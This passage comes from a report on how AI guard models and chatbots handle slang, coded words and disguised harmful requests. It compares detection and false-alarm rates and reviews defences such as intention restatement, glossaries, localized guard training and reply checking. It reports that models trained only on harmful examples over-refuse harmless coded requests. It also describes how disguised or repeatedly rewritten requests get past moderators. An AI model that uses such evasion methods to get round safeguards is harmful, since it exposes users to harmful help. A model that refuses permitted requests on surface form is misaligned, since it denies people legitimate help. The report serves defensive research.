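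| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

Compared with the large Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard caught about 11 more of roughly 140 hateful sentences but wrongly flagged about 336 more of the 973 harmless ones. That is about 30 extra false alarms for each extra catch, and the ratio would probably be higher in ordinary use, where hateful messages are rarer. The large Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds than the small one, so a better model can reduce both, whereas lowering the threshold catches more hateful sentences only by flagging more harmless ones.

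A low threshold also helps only if harmful messages score higher than harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues point out that people who groom children for abuse rely largely on praise, small talk and requests for secrecy. They imagine the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" coming from an unknown adult, and then from an older sibling planning a surprise. A system that sees only the words must give both messages the same score, so any threshold low enough to catch the adult will also flag the sibling. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public test set with such pairs for grooming, so nobody yet knows how well current guard models would separate them.

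Some false alarms also affect the people the rule is meant to protect. A teenager who describes abuse in slang may use the same terms as an abuser, and a refusal could discourage her from asking again. A low threshold for flagging her message, or one that uses "unalive", is much easier to defend when the flag leads to an offer of help.

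## Ways to make safeguards respond to meaning

A developer can intervene before anything judges a request, in the guard model, in the main model's training, or after the main model has written a reply. The right place depends on what failed. Teaching a model new vocabulary won't help if it already understood the term and answered anyway. Training it to act on meaning could help in that case, but only with terms it understands.

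### Restating the request in plain words

If a model refuses requests about "cannabis" more reliably than requests about "pot", it may help to have the model restate the request in plain terms before deciding how to respond. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) does this with two prompts. The first instructs the model to state the user's essential intention, with attention to safety, ethics and legality, but not to answer yet. The second tells it to answer while keeping to its safety rules.

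Restating "Where can a fourteen-year-old buy pot?" in plain language might give "The user wants to know where a child can buy cannabis", which is much closer to the wording that safety training covers. Restating can also prevent over-refusal, since "kill the lights" becomes "turn off the lights".

The method mainly addresses cases where the model recognizes a meaning but fails to act on it. If the model interprets "pot" as cookware, its restatement will also be about cookware and will give no reason to refuse. The instruction to consider safety may help as a hint, but the models that Mehta and Giunchiglia tested missed most harmful uses of young people's slang despite a similar hint.

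A separate filter can do the restating instead. In *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025), a model reads the whole conversation, infers what the user wants and explains its verdict. The system collects several verdicts and accepts one only if it leads by at least two votes. With five votes, the system would accept a 4 to 1 result, but after a 3 to 2 split it would send the request back for another round with the arguments for both verdicts. Voting reduces random errors, but it can't correct a misreading that all the verdicts share.

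*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) trains the model to state the intention behind a request without being prompted to do so. To create a training example, a second model receives a disguised request and the harmful request behind it, and explains how the two are connected. Harmless requests get explanations too, which should keep the trained model from treating every intention as harmful.

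Restatements also help diagnose why a safeguard failed. A wrong restatement suggests that the model misread the request, while harmful help after a correct one suggests that the model understood the request but didn't act on that understanding.

### Looking terms up

A glossary can supply slang meanings that a model lacks. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), which studies how slang spreads between Reddit forums, uses a procedure that a safeguard could adopt. A language model receives a forum's glossary, a message and the message's context. The model checks each glossary term that appears in the message and lists only those used in their slang sense.

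The model's judgement matters as much as the list. Carpenter and colleagues also ran the US Drug Enforcement Administration's list of drug slang on their 160 tweets, half of which were about opioids. The list alone flagged nearly all of them, so only about half of its flags were correct. When the researchers replaced the slang with Pokémon names, the list's recall fell from at least 95% to 10%. It still caught a few tweets because they contained other listed words. The language models did better because they could use the rest of the tweet.

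Firoozfar and colleagues note that people can replace a codeword once outsiders recognize it, so a glossary needs frequent updates. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) argues that retraining moderation systems often enough to keep up with new Chinese words is impractical, and instead has a language model search for information about them. Searching can work only after somebody has explained the term online.

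The Reddit procedure can load the glossary for the forum a message came from, but a chat request usually doesn't include the user's community. A glossary that combined many communities would list several meanings for some words, and the model would have to choose between them based on one short sentence.

Telling a model what a coded word means helps most when the model didn't already know. In Wan and colleagues' test on Chinese reviews, replacing coded words with their plain meaning greatly reduced the errors of two small models but didn't help DeepSeek-V3.2. Definitions may also let a model give a useful answer to a harmful request it used to misread, so it is safer to give them to the guard model first, or to check that the main model refuses once it has them.

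### Adapting a guard model to local slang

A developer can also train a guard model on the language of a particular place. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, adapted Llama Guard 3 to Taiwan, where people mix Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien and use slang that is rare in other Mandarin-speaking regions. They built the training data in four steps:

1. They took about 25,000 conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and about 75,000 posts from the gossip board of PTT, a large discussion site. They kept only the users' questions and the post titles.
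2. Two existing moderation services scored these texts for harm. At least two people then labelled each of the 2,939 texts that the scores singled out, and found 669 unsafe ones.
3. A model without safety training rewrote 882 harmless chatbot prompts to make them harmful. People checked the results and kept 633.
4. The researchers added 16,832 harmless prompts, so that about 7% of the whole collection was unsafe.

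They trained the guard on 16,267 of these prompts and tested it on 665 others. The counts for TWGuard follow from its published rates.

| | Llama Guard 3 | TWGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts caught (of 133) | 75 | 125 |
| Harmless prompts flagged (of 532) | 14 | 1 |
| F1 score | 0.676 | 0.965 |

About 69% of the unsafe prompts that Llama Guard 3 missed used a style of rhetorical question common on the gossip board. One example was the question of how many more years it would take for gay people to die out. Its words are ordinary Mandarin, so the guard may have interpreted them correctly but not classified the question as an attack. Another missed prompt used a Hokkien expression for sex, written with Chinese characters chosen for their sound, so Llama Guard 3 seems more likely to have misread it. But the researchers didn't test the same question in standard Mandarin, and Llama Guard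 3 might have allowed that version too.

The way its data was collected probably makes TWGuard look better than it is. The harmless prompts came from texts that the two moderation services had given low scores, and apparently no one checked them. A harmful prompt disguised well enough to get low scores from both services would therefore have counted as harmless in both the training and test data. The harmless test prompts were also easy to classify. The 1,850 prompts that the services flagged but people judged harmless would have made a harder test.

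Some of the improvement may be unrelated to Taiwanese slang. On ToxicChat, a collection of real English-language chatbot prompts, TWGuard scored 0.645, compared with a published 0.538 for Llama Guard 3. Chu and colleagues suggest that both collections contain real users' informal, ambiguous wording.

Developers with less data can still get much of the benefit. A version trained on 1,078 prompts, about half of them unsafe, had an F1 score of 0.956, although it flagged about nine of the 532 harmless prompts, compared with one for the version trained on more data.

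Other guard models use data containing invented disguises. The data for *CHILLGuard* (2026), a Chinese model, includes requests rewritten with homophones, look-alike characters, emoji and typing errors. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard in commercial use that its developers update when new disguises appear. They pair harmful and harmless examples in the same style, because a style such as classical Chinese isn't suspicious in itself. *BabelSafe* (2026) similarly makes test prompts by changing an unsafe prompt as little as possible to give it a safe purpose, such as education or protection.

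### Training on disguised requests and their harmless look-alikes

The main model needs paired examples for the same reason. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) presents a training set of about 262,000 prompts with replies. It contains plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble each kind. One harmless example uses an agreed code to discuss discrimination against left-handed people, calling the people "southpaws" and the discrimination "handedness bias". A model that learned to refuse every coded request would wrongly refuse this one.

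The researchers trained versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on different parts of this set, mixed with ordinary instructions.

| Safety examples in training | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
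| Harmful only, plain and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

These results are more direct evidence of mismatched generalization than most evidence about commercial models, because the safety training data is known. Training on plain requests nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but the model still answered more than half of the disguised ones.

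When trained without the harmless look-alikes, the model refused 136 of the 250 disguised harmless requests, compared with 4 when trained on all four kinds of example. It refused only slightly more of the harmless questions in ordinary wording (10.0% compared with 8.8%), so it had evidently learned to treat the disguise itself as a reason to refuse.

The disguises were mostly role-play, elaborate cover stories and the like, rather than slang, and the same process generated the disguised prompts for training and testing. The training also worked on an independent set of human-written jailbreak prompts, reducing the share of harmful answers from 66.0% to 14.0%. It is less certain whether it would work on single coded words. A developer who wanted to cover "pot" would need harmful and harmless requests that both use the word in its drug sense, such as a child's question about buying it and a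 parent's question about its effects. The developer would also need to choose the harmless examples carefully, because the work on refusal triggers found that they can weaken refusals of harmful requests.

Training on known disguises doesn't fully solve the problem, because users can keep changing their wording. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that after twelve rounds of rewriting, an average of 80.3% of harmful Chinese texts got past seven leading language models acting as moderators while remaining readable.

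### Checking the reply

A safeguard that misses the meaning of a request may still detect it in the main model's reply. If someone asks about "pot" and the model decodes the word but doesn't refuse, its answer may mention cannabis, smoking and dealers. A safeguard that checks the reply can then catch the problem even if it can't decode the slang.

In *AutoDefense* (2024), a model analyses the intention of a text, infers three prompts that could have produced it, and uses them to judge whether the text is acceptable. In one example, the text is a list of tools for cutting down a stop sign. The list contains no forbidden words, but the prompts likely to have produced it are about damaging a road sign.

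Checking a model's replies works less well when the replies are also coded. A model may repeat the user's slang, or write a slogan whose hateful meaning only an in-group will notice. Nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's harmful replies to the dog whistles in DogBench were implicit in this way, so a checker that missed the hidden meanings would have passed them. The checker also needs the request as input, because generic advice doesn't show what the user wants it for.

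Another practical problem is that chatbots usually show a reply while the model is still writing it, so a service has to delay the text or risk removing an answer that the user has already started to read.

### Judging what a message does

Sabadin and colleagues propose that safeguards look for what a message does, such as asking for secrecy, demanding payment, threatening someone or cutting a person off from friends. They draw on research into grooming, including a study of 24 chat logs in which offenders built trust, isolated the child and tested whether the child would comply. These strategies can occur in any language, whereas a list of phrases from one language helps little in another.

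If the proposal is right, a system that recognizes harmful behaviour should separate harmful messages from harmless look-alikes about as well as a native speaker can. Its performance should also vary less between languages than that of a system that relies on vocabulary.

The researchers test the separation with AUC, the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen harmful message higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. They compare it with the balanced accuracy of individual annotators, which is the average of the share of harmful messages an annotator identifies and the share of harmless ones the annotator clears. A system fails if it is reliably worse than the annotators.

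They applied this standard to five existing systems in 11 languages, using hateful sentences without slurs or other explicit insults, and harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. The systems fell short in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The table shows the results for the three guard models in some of the languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Annotators |
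|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Mandarin | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The guard models passed in French because the annotators labelled 55% of the harmless sentences as hateful. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, the larger guards were hardly better than the small one.

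Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems still judge largely by form. The scores don't prove this, because a system that tried to judge behaviour in a language it barely understood would fail too. The larger guards' remaining errors in English are better evidence, because those guards have plenty of English training data. The guards were also doing an unfamiliar task, since their developers built them to check requests to chatbots.

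No one has properly tested either prediction. A proper test would need both a system designed to recognize behaviour and the missing test pairs, such as the same request for secrecy from a stranger and from a sibling. Sabadin and colleagues want native speakers to write or check these pairs, with new ones at regular intervals because harmful vocabulary changes faster than harmful behaviour.

Sabadin and colleagues accept that a system judging messages by their function still has to understand coded language. It would also need to read more of a conversation than a single-message filter does, which means inspecting more private messages.

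### Young users

In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model that checks both sides of conversations between young people and chatbots. They used real chats donated by 15 people aged 13 to 21 and thousands of generated ones, and labelled risks such as grooming, manipulation and emotional dependence.

YouthSafe caught 89% of the risky exchanges in a test set of 2,921. Aegis, the guard it was built on, caught 66% when given the new risk categories, and Llama Guard 3 caught 8%. OpenAI's moderation service caught 5%, mostly because it is designed to detect other kinds of content and can't take new categories.

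The published scores imply that YouthSafe also flagged about 21% of the harmless exchanges. Risky exchanges made up 63% of the test but 23% of the real chats the researchers collected. If YouthSafe had the same error rates in the real chats, about 56% of its flags there would be correct, compared with 88% in the test.

Yu and colleagues mention that teenagers' role-play is full of slang, but they don't score slang separately from other wording, so their results don't show how well YouthSafe decodes it. Its errors suggest that it has trouble with tone and context. It flagged a playful exchange with a fictional killer, and missed one in which a young person mentioned bullies who used to say "shut up". It also judged each exchange without the earlier conversation, so it could miss a risk that builds slowly.

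In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) argue that guards and benchmarks often check for the wrong thing. Of the 144 risk categories they could classify from 17 published systems and policies, 104 describe what a model says and 25 describe what a user intends. Another 15 describe the user's own situation or the effect on the user, but none covers a child who reports that someone is hurting them. The audit includes the categories behind YouthSafe.

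They then sent five invented messages to six chatbots in August 2026. In one, a child asks for help with homework about volcanoes and mentions being hurt at home. People who interview children would respond to such a remark with an open question that doesn't suggest an answer, such as "What happened?" None of the 30 replies included one. When a child said that a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret, all six chatbots recognized the harm and refused to help hide it. The chatbots did much worse when the child mentioned their own situation in passing.

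The audit used only five messages, and its two authors scored the replies themselves. It also can't show that the missing category caused the poor replies, because the main model writes them and its training may have little to do with a guard's categories. But the results matter for coded language because a passing remark about an injury hides its meaning without using any coded term, so no glossary could reveal it.

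Adding a category for such remarks could do harm if the system blocks every flagged message. Telling a parent could be dangerous if the parent is the abuser. Egal and Taskin therefore treat choosing a response as a problem as hard as detection, and don't propose a detector.

### When to ask, offer support or refuse

Refusal makes sense when the meaning is clear and an answer would help someone do harm, but a clarifying question can be better when the meaning is unclear. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) includes instructions for judging replies to ambiguous requests, which count any reply as unsafe if it would help with the harmful reading. The paper also describes asking a clarifying question as a way to resolve the ambiguity without refusing.

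Asking what the user means by a word is safer than asking why they want the information. Suppose someone asks where to buy "pot", and the model checks whether they mean a cooking pot or a plant pot. A user who wants cannabis gains nothing by claiming to want a cooking pot, because they will only get advice about kitchen shops. A question about purpose is easier to exploit, because a user who claims to be a researcher may get the harmful information, and the model can't verify the claim.

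A model that asks a clarifying question about every ambiguous word becomes tiresome, so it should ask only when the possible meanings call for different replies. It shouldn't ask what "pot" means in "a pot for her lilies". It also shouldn't ask a user to confirm an obvious meaning and then provide harmful help once they do.

When someone may be in danger, the model shouldn't wait until it is certain before offering help. It can answer "I want to unalive myself" with concern and ask whether the user is safe. If the remark was a joke, offering help does little harm. If the same user asks for a method, the model can decline to give one and still offer support.

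### What developers report about their own tests

Developers describe their models and tests in documents called model cards or system cards. They often state a guard model's coverage as a number of languages, such as 17 for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard. These counts are a poor guide to how well a model handles slang. Qwen3Guard's training data included roughly 107,000 Mandarin prompts, more than six times TWGuard's whole training set. Yet in its stricter setting it flagged 21 harmless prompts in the Taiwanese test, 18 of them about politics.

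Readers also can't learn much from a safeguard's risk categories about how thoroughly, if at all, its developers tested it on slang. Llama Guard 3's definitions describe the kinds of reply it should catch, such as replies that encourage violent crime, but not the wording its developers tested.

Anyone choosing a safeguard should check whether its documentation reports separate results for coded terms. Useful tests include the same harmful requests in standard and coded wording, as well as harmless requests that use the same coded terms. The documentation should also date the vocabulary tested, since a safeguard that scores well on old slang may still miss new slang.

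The number of test cases also matters. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, a test needs about 200 cases for each language or dialect to reliably detect one where the rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points. A developer comparing standard wording with slang would probably need test sets of a similar size, with separate sets for harmful and harmless requests.
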